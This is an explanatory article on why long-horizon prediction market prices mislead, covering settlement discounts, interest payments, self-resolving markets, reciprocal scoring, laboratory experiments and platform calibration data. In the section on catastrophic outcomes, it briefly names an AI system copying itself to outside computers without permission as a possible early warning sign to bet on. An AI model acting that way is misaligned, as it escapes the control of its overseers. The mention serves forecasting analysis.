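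The drift towards 50% depends on how traders' beliefs are distributed. Page and Clemen proved that it occurs for small amounts of discounting if beliefs slightly more extreme than the price are more common than beliefs slightly less extreme. A symmetric distribution with a single peak meets that condition. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders with *b* at 1.1 and 1.2, and found the same drift whether or not the traders were risk-averse.

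Antweiler's model has the same cut-off points if *b* is the growth of an outside investment over the waiting time. Maresca extended the model to traders who differ in their attitude to risk and can also buy stocks. For an event two years away with a true chance of 5%, the extended model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents, though the pricing error in Maresca's simulated markets was far smaller.

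These models also imply a maximum price. Even a trader who is certain of the event won't pay more than 1/*b*. With savings accounts paying 5% and a year to go, nobody should trade above about 95 cents or below about 5. Page and Clemen nevertheless found such trades on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. They suggested that people trading at those prices might enjoy gambling or want to influence what the public sees, in which case the most extreme long-term prices come from the traders who care least about profit.

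### The settlement discount

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price of a contract as

P = E[X] × D(τ), where D(τ) = exp(−*r*τ).

X is the contract's payout, either $1 or nothing, so its expected value E[X] is the probability of the event. τ is the number of years until winners can collect their money, and *r* is the annual return that traders require for locking money up. D(τ) is then today's value of a guaranteed dollar at settlement. The required return includes both interest and compensation for the risk that the platform fails or resolves the question wrongly.

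If an event has a 99% chance of happening, its contract settles in two years, and *r* is 4%, then D is exp(−0.08), or 0.923, and the price is 0.99 × 0.923, or 91.4 cents. Of the 8.6 cents missing from a full dollar, 1 cent reflects doubt about the event and 7.6 cents are the settlement discount. Someone who reads the price as a probability will think the event has an 8.6% chance of not happening, almost nine times the true chance of 1%.

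An observer can't tell from the price alone how much of the gap is due to doubt, because a contract on a completely certain event would also cost 91.4 cents if traders required 4.5% instead of 4%. The price also rises without any news, to 95.1 cents after one year and 99 cents just before settlement, and an observer could easily mistake this for growing confidence.

For example, the No contract on Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents for months. At that price, $1,000 of No contracts would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. Traders could therefore have been practically certain of the answer and still been unwilling to pay more.

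In a chain of events, the discount also distorts conditional probabilities, because later stages settle later. Suppose a company has a 98% chance of releasing a model next week, and a 97% chance of both releasing it and keeping it available for two years. If the company releases the model, the probability that it stays available is 0.97/0.98, or 99%. But the joint contract costs only 89.5 cents because of the two-year wait, and dividing that by the release contract's price of about 98 cents gives 91%.

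### Why the unlikely side becomes too expensive

The formula can't hold for both sides of a question at once. In the 99% example, it puts Yes at 91.4 cents and No at 0.9 cents, a total of 92.3. But Polymarket lets anyone exchange a Yes and No pair for $1 at any time, so a trader could buy both and make 7.7 cents immediately. Such purchases push the total back up to $1. The order book has the same effect, since the two buyers of a new pair must together pay $1.

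If the likely side costs 91.4 cents, the unlikely side must cost about 8.6 cents, more than nine times its value under the formula. Informed traders have no reason to correct this, because betting against the unlikely side means buying the likely side, which earns them only the 4% they require. The losers are people who buy long shots for fun or overestimate their chances.

Dividing a price by D therefore corrects only the near-certain side. Here it turns 91.4 cents into 99%, but it would turn 8.6 cents into 9.3%, even further from the true 1%. The probability of the unlikely side has to be calculated from the price of the other side. Near 50 cents, buyers of either side give up about the same interest, so the price can be roughly right even though fewer people trade.

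Deadline ladders are particularly vulnerable. Suppose informed traders are sure that some AI event will never happen, and they require a 4% return a year. They would pay about 96, 89 and 82 cents for a No contract with one, three and five years to run. Yes could then trade at 4, 11 and 18 cents, if somebody wanted to buy it. Reading the five-year price as a probability would give an 18% chance to an event that informed traders are sure will never happen.

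### Paying interest on positions

As a remedy, Antweiler proposes that the market operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that suit each trader's attitude to risk. If a position earned exactly what its owner could earn elsewhere, waiting would cost nothing and D would equal 1.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024. Polymarket followed in September 2025, with 4% a year on selected long-running markets. These rates are close to what a good savings account pays, but many traders compare them with the stock market. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), a post by a developer of the play-money site PlayMoney, looks at a similar scheme at Interactive Brokers, which pays half a percentage point less than the US central bank's rate. The post estimates that over ten years a trader would still need an edge of about 20%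 to match traditional investments.

Another weakness, Maresca points out, is that platforms pay interest on a position's current value. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents has invested $500. If the price then falls to 25 cents, the trader earns interest on only $250 and may still lose the whole stake. A $500 government bond would keep paying the same interest if its price fell, and its holder would not risk losing the whole stake.

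For the best traders, the alternative to a long-term contract may be a series of shorter bets rather than bonds or stocks. Page and Clemen found more bias in Intrade's long-term prices even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. They noted that a trader who makes 2% per trade earns more than 10% in five trades, and gives up that return by locking money away. Interest would have to be well above the bank rate to attract these traders.

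Paying interest on only some markets could increase the settlement discount in the others. Gebele and Matthes describe a trader who holds both Yes and No in a market that pays 4%, and so collects the interest without betting on anything. Traders with that option might demand a higher return from the platform's other markets. Gebele and Matthes had not yet seen this effect clearly in the data. Maresca's simulations suggest, though, that interest can restore most of the accuracy lost to waiting.

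A reader's comment on the blog post *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a different fix, trading a 2030 question in money that can't be spent until 2030. In the 99% example, a claim on a dollar in two years costs 92.3 cents today. Traders could price Yes at 0.99 of a claim and No at 0.01, and could exchange a pair for one claim instead of a dollar in cash. Both sides then have the same discount, so the prices match the probabilities again. But somebody has to issue these claims, and traders have to trust the issuer to pay.

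### Turning linked positions back into cash

Polymarket also shortens the lock-up in some markets where exactly one of several outcomes will happen. Suppose the question is which of three companies, A, B or C, will lead a ranking. A trader holds one No contract on A and one on B. If A or B wins, the pair pays $1. If C wins, it pays $2. The pair is therefore equivalent to a guaranteed $1 plus a Yes contract on C, and the platform lets the trader exchange it for those. The trader can spend the dollar immediately, and only the money in the C contract stays locked up until the market resolves.

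In general, *m* No contracts on different outcomes are equivalent to *m* − 1 dollars plus Yes contracts on all the remaining outcomes. Gebele and Matthes show what this does to the price of near-certain No contracts. If the *m* outcomes have almost no chance, the average price of No is about

1 − (1 − D)/*m*.

With two years to go and *r* at 4%, the discount on a single No contract is 7.7 cents. It falls to 3.8 cents if a trader can convert two contracts, and to 1.1 cents if the trader can convert seven.

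Conversion doesn't help with a single yes/no question, such as whether a company will announce a proof, because there are no other outcomes to combine. It also requires that one of the listed outcomes must happen, so it doesn't work in markets like Kalshi's on coding models, where an unlisted company can win. Trading or conversion fees reduce the benefit further.

The same arithmetic could work for a deadline ladder. A trader who holds both No on "before 2027" and Yes on "before 2028" will always receive at least a dollar, so a platform could release that dollar immediately and leave the trader with a contract that pays only if the event happens during 2027.

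### Chains of yearly markets

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes replacing one long market with a series of short ones. Its example is whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. With about six and a half years to go, buying No at 90 cents would earn only about 1.5% a year. Under the proposal, traders in a 2024 market would bet on whether the 2025 market will lean towards Yes or No thirty days after it opens. Traders in the 2025 market would bet on the 2026 market in the same way, and so on until the last market, which would settle on whether the discovery had been made. Traders would never have to wait more than about a year to be paid.

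In a comment below the post, a reader explains a problem with the details. Suppose the question is whether the first roll of a die in 2030 will be a six. The chance is about 17%, so every market in the chain will lean towards No. Traders who foresee this will price every market except the last near zero, so those prices won't reflect the 17% chance.

Alternatively, each contract can pay the next market's price, such as 17 cents if that market stands at 17%. This preserves the probability but brings back the discount. If traders require 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 costs 96.1 cents one year before the end. A contract that will pay 96.1 cents in a year costs 92.3 cents today, the same as a single two-year contract.

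Splitting the wait into a chain of yearly markets doesn't give traders a reason to correct a mistaken price either. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, but this year's market and next year's are both at 30 cents. A trader who buys No for 70 cents this year only gets 70 cents back if next year's price is still 30 cents. The trader makes money only if other people notice the mistake in the meantime, or by repeating the bet every year until the last market resolves on the actual outcome. In a liquid market, traders who expect the price to correct within a year can already buy now and sell then, so the chain adds little. When liquidity is low, the chain adds a risk of manipulation, because traders with a large position in this year's market can profit by moving the price in next year's.

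### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, go further and pay forecasters without ever checking the outcome. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has some private information, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. Nobody knows in advance who will be last.
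3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. The market pays everyone else according to how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one.

If a forecaster changes the probability from *q* to *q*′ and the final forecast is *f*, the payment is

*b* × [*f* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*))],

where *b* is again a fixed sum of money, as in the LMSR. This is the LMSR payment with the final forecast in place of the outcome. With *b* at $100, a forecaster who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains $16.70 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses $8.72 if it is 50%.

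The last forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the others. If that person is honest and better informed than the earlier forecasters, an earlier forecaster's best guess of the last forecast is their own probability. Anyone who expected the last forecast to be higher than their own should already have raised theirs.

But the last forecaster also learns from the earlier reports, so a forecaster might exaggerate to influence the final number. Agreement pays more when both forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, which adds to the temptation. If the reports were hidden, forecasters would instead understate what their information shows, moving towards the estimate of someone who lacks it. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the reports visible and make sure that enough people with independent information come between each paid forecaster and the end for the effect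 of one false report to fade.

Their formula gives the number of later forecasters required to guarantee that the expected final forecast is within one percentage point of an earlier forecaster's honest belief. If each later forecaster has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, the number is 45. If the clues are right 90% of the time, it is 11.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy rests on five assumptions:

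- Everyone is fully rational and cares only about expected profit, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone would give the same probability if they had the same information, and everyone knows this too.
- Different private information always leads to different probabilities, so people can work out what a forecaster knew from the forecast.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one person's information says nothing about another's.
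- Everyone's information is at least somewhat useful, and nobody's is close to decisive.

The second and fourth are hard to accept for AI questions. AI experts who have read the same papers still disagree widely. They also learn from the same announcements and test results, so if a published score is misleading, most of them will make the same error, and adding more forecasters won't remove it.

Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, all but the last few participants earn zero, which Srinivasan and colleagues count as an advantage over simpler designs that reward empty agreement. Collusion pays better: if all participants agree to move an opening forecast of 50% to 99% and leave it there, the sponsor owes them about $64 plus the flat fees, whatever the truth is.

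Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of paying people for answers that nobody can check. The simplest ones pay a player for matching another player's answer, which can discourage precise answers. In Lehmann's example, a player who sees a picture of an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" even if they know the exact species, because the other player probably doesn't. Lehmann concluded that the evidence for the methods reviewed is too limited and weak to recommend using them yet, partly because participants struggle to understand most of them.

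Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, has produced one of the more encouraging results. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people, those paid to predict the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record, were significantly more accurate than those without such an incentive. But the superforecasters' own rewards depended on what really happened, whereas rewards in a fully self-resolving market do not.

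When checking answers is expensive but possible, even a small chance of checking them helps. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honest probabilities if the sponsor checks only some of the answers. For example, a sponsor could ask for forecasts of ten expensive model evaluations, run one at random, and pay forecasters based on that one. Forecasters would still do best by being honest on all ten, although the smaller expected reward would give them less reason to research carefully.

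### When a Yes would make the payout worthless

For some of the most important questions about AI, a market can't reward correct forecasts of the worst outcome, however long traders wait. Lehmann compares a question about global catastrophe to asking an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt. If the firm can pay the employee only if it survives, the employee's best answer is zero, whatever the real risk. A contract on AI causing human extinction can never reward a correct Yes, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Such contracts also can't build up a record of calibration, because every one that anyone settles will have resolved No.

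Less extreme outcomes can also change what money is worth. Suppose a trader gives an event a probability *q*, and a dollar after the event would be worth *v* times as much to the trader as a dollar without it. Leaving interest aside, the trader is indifferent between Yes and No at a price of

*qv* / (*qv* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 30% and *v* is 1, that price is 30 cents. The price falls to 4 cents if money would lose nine-tenths of its value, and rises to 46 cents if money would be worth twice as much. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, it is unclear even whether money would become more or less valuable. Money might matter less if AI made most goods cheap, or more if people lost their jobs and had to live on savings.

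Lock-up can push such prices the other way. A Manifold market once put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%, a price that *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* treats as distorted. A Yes bet could never pay out, so traders interested only in profit should have pushed the price towards zero. But a No buyer had to put up 70 units of play money and wait more than six years to win 30. Some people may also have bought Yes to express a view. The 30% is therefore weak evidence of what traders believed.

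One response is to pay forecasters before the event for agreeing with a later, better-informed forecast. This avoids the payout problem but has all the weaknesses of self-resolving markets. Another is to bet on an earlier stage that would occur while money still has its usual value, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission. Such a contract can settle normally, but no market then corrects traders' estimates of how likely the warning sign is to lead to the catastrophe.

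For questions that only a future AGI could answer, a sponsor could promise to pay forecasters once AGI exists. They may have to wait many years, and the payment may never come. But the risk of dying first matters less than it seems to. Suppose a $100 bet returns $130 next year, and there is a 40% chance that nobody survives until then. The expected payment is only $78, but anyone who wasn't going to spend the $100 this year should still take the bet, because money left in the bank would also be useless to them if they died.

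People can also reverse the order of payment. Someone who expects a catastrophe could receive $100 now and promise to repay $200 in five years if the world is still there. If safe investments return 4% a year, the loan favors the borrower on average when the chance of catastrophe is above 39%, and the lender when it is below. The borrower can enjoy the money while it still has value, but the lender has to wait five years and trust the borrower to repay. If the lender sees a 10% chance of default, the loan is worth making only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 32%.

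## Controlled experiments on delay, thin markets and complex questions

Trading records make it hard to measure how much waiting distorts prices, because distant events are usually also harder to forecast. A market on an event in 2030 may be inaccurate because traders don't want to lock up their money, or because nobody knows much about 2030. In an experiment, a researcher can vary the wait while keeping traders' information the same. The researcher can also set the true probability, and so measure a price's error directly.

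### Ten AI traders and a two-year wait

Maresca ran 400 such markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead of people. Each trader started with $10,000. The instructions gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. They traded on a single unnamed event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. Maresca didn't tell them the probability, but showed each trader the results of 200 random draws with the same probability. A trader might see, for example, that 12 of the 200 draws had come up Yes.

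The traders then had ten rounds to buy and sell Yes and No contracts through an order book. Afterwards they divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one modelled on the US stock market. In half of the markets the event was four days away, and both investments earned almost nothing. In the other half it was two years away, and the safe investment earned 8% while the risky one had an expected return of 20%. Half of the markets of each length paid interest on contracts at the same rate as the safe investment, so there were four versions with 100 markets each.

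| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between bid and ask (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Average trading volume | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

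The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error without interest and 0.12 with it, about 83% less. The traders also stated a probability in every round, and the gap between the final price and their average estimate grew by 0.71 points, almost the same as the increase in error without interest. This fits the opportunity-cost explanation, in which traders can see that a price is wrong but have better uses for their money.

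Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a distortion of about 6 points, and Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. Comparing 0.72 with 6 exaggerates the difference, though, because the 6 points are a shift in one direction, while the 0.72 is an increase in an average error that was already 2 points without any delay. It is fairer to compare total errors: the two-year price is about 6.5 points from the truth in the model, and the simulated prices ended 2.8 points away, which is still less than half.

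The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on participation. Maresca's main results measure accuracy with the last traded price. With the midpoint between bid and ask instead, the two-year wait added only 0.40 points to the final error, which could easily be chance (p = 0.112), and the benefit of interest was no longer statistically significant. The change in traders' holdings is far too large to be chance, and Maresca suggests that it may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because markets with little money in them are easier to manipulate. Interest did not fully restore liquidity, since the final gap between bid and ask was still about twice as wide in the two-year markets.

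People might respond differently to a real two-year wait than language models do to one described in their instructions. Maresca also dropped traders with low risk tolerance because they rarely bought contracts in pilot runs, so the experiment leaves out the traders most likely to avoid a long market. The experiment also paid interest once, on the value of the contracts when trading ended, instead of on their changing value over two years.

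For staged outcomes, the biggest limitation is that nothing happened during the wait. With a real two-year contract on a mathematics prize, there might be an announcement and a verification before the contract ends, and its owner could sell after either. Maresca's traders had a single event and no chance to sell after the tenth round, so the 0.72 points can't simply be applied to each stage of a chain.

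Most of the error in these markets was unrelated to waiting. A trader who reported the share of Yes results in their 200 draws would have been off by about 1.2 points on average, and pooling all ten traders' draws would have cut that to about 0.4. Even the four-day markets, with only one yes/no question to price, ended 2.0 points from the truth. In all four versions, the errors grew as trading went on.

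### Three people and eight possible results

Questions with linked outcomes are harder still. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008; published in *Management Science* in 2010) tested four ways of combining forecasts on groups of three Caltech students.

In the simple task, the researchers secretly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each student saw between two and four flips, and the group had to forecast another flip of the same coin. The complex task used three coins in a hidden order. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%, but one of those two matched the 20% coin in two-thirds of flips. Each student saw three, five or seven rounds of flips, and the group had to give a probability to each of the eight possible results of a further round.

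The groups used these methods:

- an order book, with a separate contract for each result
- pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, where the holders of winning tickets share the pool
- an automated market maker using the LMSR
- an iterated poll, also known as the Delphi method, in which everyone states probabilities, sees the group's average and answers again, for five rounds

In the poll, the researchers applied a logarithmic score to the final average and paid everyone in the group the same amount. The table shows how far, on average, each method's forecast was from the one someone would calculate after seeing all the flips. The last column shows how often each method beat the forecast anyone could have calculated before seeing any flips.

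| Method | Error with two results | Error with eight results | Beat the no-flips forecast (eight results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% |
| LMSR market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% |

The order book and the poll did about equally well when there were two possible outcomes, but with eight, the poll did best and the order book worst. The poll's lead over the order book is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its lead over the LMSR could be (p = 0.32). Only four groups used each method in each task.

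The order book failed mainly because three students couldn't keep eight contracts priced. They made about half as many trades per minute as in the simple task, and 46% of the trades were in the two most popular contracts. They even got prices wrong when no private information was needed. Three tails had a 32% chance whatever the order of the coins, but the order book's price for it was less accurate than any other method's.

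Healy and colleagues also looked for students who first moved the forecast away from the right answer and later towards it, a sign of bluffing. They counted 14 in the order book and 3 in the poll, where a misleading answer would have cost the bluffer as much as everyone else. Averaging the poll answers also limited the damage one confused student could do, whereas with the LMSR the last person to trade sets the price.

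Part of the advantage came from a subsidy. In the complex task, the poll and the LMSR paid out an average of 35 cents per student per round, while order-book traders could win money only from each other. Most exchanges don't pay people to correct the prices of obscure contracts, so an AI question with three interested traders is likely to be neglected in the same way. A popular contract on the leading AI company has far more traders and is closer to the simple task.

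The strict chain of announcement, verification and prize has four possible outcomes, so it falls between the two tasks in complexity. If only a few people know much about its stages, these experiments give a reason to ask those people repeatedly and average their answers rather than open a separate order book for each stage. Metaculus and expert panels do something similar, but Metaculus forecasters compete with each other, so they lack the shared reward that Healy and colleagues thought was one reason the students answered honestly.

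Even the poll usually did worse than ignoring the flips. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009) describes similar difficulties. Groups of three people forecast three linked events, and groups of six forecast eight, which can combine in 256 ways. In the smaller groups, each person saw past results for only two of the three events, much as one AI specialist might follow model releases and another benchmark scores. Separate markets for each event gave worse forecasts than individuals working alone. A market that took bets on combinations and cleared them in batches helped with three events but not with eight. An automated market maker based on Hanson's scoring rule helped in both cases, and more with eight. But no method was as accurate as a participant reasoning correctly from their own evidence would have been.

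Hanson was more favorable in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, writing that laboratory experiments had confirmed that a few traders can manage a large set of linked forecasts accurately. The evidence supports this in comparison with simple markets, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are good enough to rely on.

### News that arrives in steps

Traders in the two coin tasks received no news during trading. Shachat and Srinivasan (2011), in *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, came closer to a staged outcome. Eight people traded a contract for nine periods, and a new clue about the result arrived after each of the first eight periods. In one version everybody saw every clue, and in another the traders received the clues privately, in random order.

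When the clues were private, the market pooled none of the information. Prices settled at whatever level the group had come to regard as normal. A trader who sees a steady price may conclude that others have good reasons for it and give too little weight to their own clue. This matters for AI outcomes because many of the early steps are private. Employees know that a training run has gone badly, or that a proof has a gap, long before any announcement. During those months, the price may be steady only because nobody has traded on what they know.

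Such failures are fairly common in the laboratory. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several other experiments in which a single asset was badly mispriced when private information was scattered among traders, and contrasts them with the better record of markets outside the laboratory. Those markets usually have more traders, who can stay away when they know nothing. A market on an obscure step in an AI project may have few of these advantages.

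### Paying forecasters without an outcome

Some late stages are so distant that a sponsor can't wait to see who was right. One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, compared with ordinary scoring in the experiment mentioned earlier. They asked online participants ten questions in early June 2021 about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on June 30. Everyone received $5, and each of three randomly assigned groups had five prizes of $100:

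- In the first group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes.
- In the second, which used reciprocal scoring, they went to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.
- In the third, the winners were drawn at random.

The main measure was the error of each person's middle estimate. The median participant under ordinary scoring, which paid for accuracy, beat the median participant in the lottery group by 0.19 standard deviations. Reciprocal scoring did almost as well, at 0.18. A second measure used the full range of values that people considered likely. On this measure, the gain was 0.29 for ordinary scoring and 0.19 for reciprocal scoring, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Participants spent a similar amount of time on the survey under both methods, with a median of 44 minutes for reciprocal scoring and 41 for ordinary scoring.

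Lehmann points out that this differs from the method's basic idea, in which two groups predict each other. The participants were predicting the answers of proven experts, which they may have assumed would be close to the truth. The 17 superforecasters were clearly more accurate on the main measure than any other group. A sponsor could copy this arrangement to forecast next year's AI benchmark scores, but no panel has a proven record of forecasting AI over twenty years.

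In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predict each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams reached similar conclusions, which the researchers judged reasonable in hindsight. The estimates can't be scored directly, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country didn't adopt.

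In one encouraging test, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* compared ordinary markets with otherwise identical self-resolving ones, which settle on features of the market itself. Their average accuracy was practically equal. The proposed explanation is that traders who must guess what other traders will do take the question at face value, because that is the obvious way to coordinate. A different convention could be more profitable if more money were at stake or if traders could talk to each other.

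Other results are mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of unlikely events as much as the Brier score did. This is promising for unlikely late stages. But in a study of Australian box-office revenues, people were much less accurate when paid for being close to the median forecast than when paid for being close to the truth, although the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. Lehmann advises comparing forecasts directly with the truth when possible. In a staged AI forecast, a sponsor could pay forecasters based on real outcomes for the announcement and verification stages, and use reciprocal scoring only for consequences decades away. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes the method for such long-range questions, but the direct comparison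 with ordinary scoring covered less than four weeks.

Like the simpler schemes that pay for matching answers, reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. An employee of an AI company who learns that an unreleased model has failed an important test does best by giving the answer that the other team will give without that knowledge. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That helps with an overlooked article in a foreign language, but all 50 will probably miss a test result that the company has kept secret.

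## Trading records: accuracy by horizon, liquidity and subject

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows an event's true probability, so researchers gather many contracts that traded at similar prices and count how many paid out. Kalshi and Polymarket have now settled enough contracts for researchers to break these counts down by subject and by length of time before settlement.

### Prices that are too close to 50%

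Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on about 429,000 contracts from the two platforms, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject, by size and by the time left until the contract closed, and fitted this equation to each group:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = *a* + *b* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the price and P is the chance that a contract at that price pays out. Changing *a* moves all the probabilities up or down together, and *b* is called the recalibration slope. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices match the probabilities. Prices are too far from 50% if *b* is below 1 and too close to 50% if *b* is above 1, in which case contracts on likely events cost too little and contracts on unlikely ones cost too much.

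When *a* is 0, the equation simplifies to P = *p*^*b* / [*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*]. For Kalshi's political contracts with two days to a week left, *b* was 1.83. A price of 70 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and a price of 30 cents to about 17%.

Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour before the close and 1.32 more than a month before it. The slope varied widely by subject. The last column of this table shows what a price of 70 cents would mean with more than a month to go, leaving out *a*.

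| Subject | Slope, last hour | Slope, 2 days to 1 week | Slope, over a month | Probability at 70 cents, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket, where the average political slope was 1.45. Sports prices were nearly right in the week before the close, but too near 50% earlier. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, possibly because traders overreact to new weather forecasts.

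Small differences in the table mean little. Thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result, so they provide far less evidence than thousands of independent trades would. After accounting for this, Le estimated that about half of the variation between groups was noise, but the political pattern remained.

Political prices were informative despite having the worst calibration of the six subjects. Their Brier score was the lowest, at 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. Political traders were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but didn't move prices far enough in either direction. The low score may also reflect easier questions. Consistent overcaution is less of a problem for people using the forecasts than ignorance would be, because the equation can correct it.

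Le gives no separate calibration slope for AI contracts. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a group called "Other", along with celebrity events and internet memes. This group contains 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts, and Le didn't estimate its calibration. The slope for AI can't be worked out from the other subjects either, because when Le used the pattern in some subjects to predict the slope in a subject left out of the calculation, the predictions were poor. A 70-cent AI contract with more than a month to go could therefore have a 69% chance of paying out, as in entertainment, or an 81% chance, as in politics and sports.

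### What near-certain contracts reveal about waiting

Older records from Intrade have a similar pattern. Page and Clemen found in 2013 that its prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a contract expired, but that for distant events, likely outcomes were priced too low and unlikely ones too high. An earlier study of the Iowa markets, *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets*, found prices accurate at both long and short horizons. Intrade's records fit the theory that traders dislike locking up their money, but they don't show how much of the error was due to that dislike.

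Gebele and Matthes tried to separate these causes using Polymarket contracts whose outcomes were hardly in doubt. They selected markets in which either Yes or No stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days in a row and the price didn't later reverse sharply. For their main estimates, they excluded markets that let traders convert positions into cash.

For each waiting time, they then looked at the most expensive of these contracts, assuming traders had almost no doubt left about them. If the most expensive contracts with 180 days to go cost 98 cents, a buyer earns 2 cents on 98 in about half a year, equivalent to 4.2% a year. Repeating this calculation for other waiting times gives an estimate of the settlement discount at each horizon. If traders still had some doubt, the estimated return would be too high.

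Gebele and Matthes used three versions of the estimate, based on the lowest return on any near-certain contract and the returns at the 0.1st and 0.5th percentiles. They then checked how much each version reduced the horizon effect, the tendency of near-certain contracts to be priced further below their actual success rate the longer they have to run.

| Estimate of the required return | Average return per year | Extra underpricing per 100 days (percentage points) | Reduction in the horizon effect |
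|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1.68 | – |
| Lowest return | 3.06% | 0.88 | 48% |
| 0.1st percentile | 4.36% | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.5th percentile | 6.89% | 0.21 | 88% |

The discount therefore explains between 48% and 88% of the horizon effect in near-certain contracts. When Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another, it explained slightly more, between 56% and 93%, so the result does not come only from estimating and testing the discount on the same events.

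The lower figures are safer. The 88% estimate uses somewhat cheaper contracts, some of which may have been cheaper because traders were less sure of the outcome. Dropping markets that later reversed also removes some favorites that lost. Long-running markets have more time to reverse, so dropping those that did may make favorites far from resolution look more underpriced than they were.

The discount also varied with market design. Near-certain contracts that traders could convert into cash stayed closer to $1 at most horizons, and those in markets with six to eight outcomes stayed closer than those in markets with three to five, as the theory predicts.

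Kalshi's near-certain prices were also closer to $1 than Polymarket's and changed less with the waiting time. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which would produce this difference, but the two platforms also have different traders, fees and contracts. The effect of Polymarket's 4% payments is hard to see because, by the time they began, the contracts that determined the estimate had a median of about 38 days left, compared with 144 before the 2024 US election.

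A small discount remains even after the event, while traders wait for the platform to resolve the market. One contract was on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian railroad station by August 31, 2025. Once it was clear that it hadn't, owners of No contracts could wait for the dollar or sell immediately for 99.9 cents. Some accounts specialize in buying such contracts. The most successful one that Gebele and Matthes identified made about $23,600 from nearly 35,000 trades, with a median profit of 4 cents.

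### How much is discounting and how much is ignorance

The discount explains much of why distant near-certain contracts are too cheap, but it explains very little of why distant forecasts are less accurate overall. Gebele and Matthes calculated Brier scores for their sample before and after the correction:

| Time until settlement | Brier score, uncorrected | Brier score, corrected | Reduction in calibration error |
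|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 0.0323 | 0.0323 | 1% |
| 30–60 days | 0.0632 | 0.0630 | 5% |
| 60–120 days | 0.0849 | 0.0847 | 12% |
| 120–180 days | 0.0856 | 0.0849 | 12% |
| More than 180 days | 0.1070 | 0.1063 | 20% |

The uncorrected score rises by about 0.075 from the shortest wait to the longest, and the correction removes less than 0.001 of this increase. Even perfect calibration would lower the score for waits of more than 180 days only from 0.107 to about 0.102. Almost all of what remains reflects what traders didn't know, including things that nobody could have known six months ahead.

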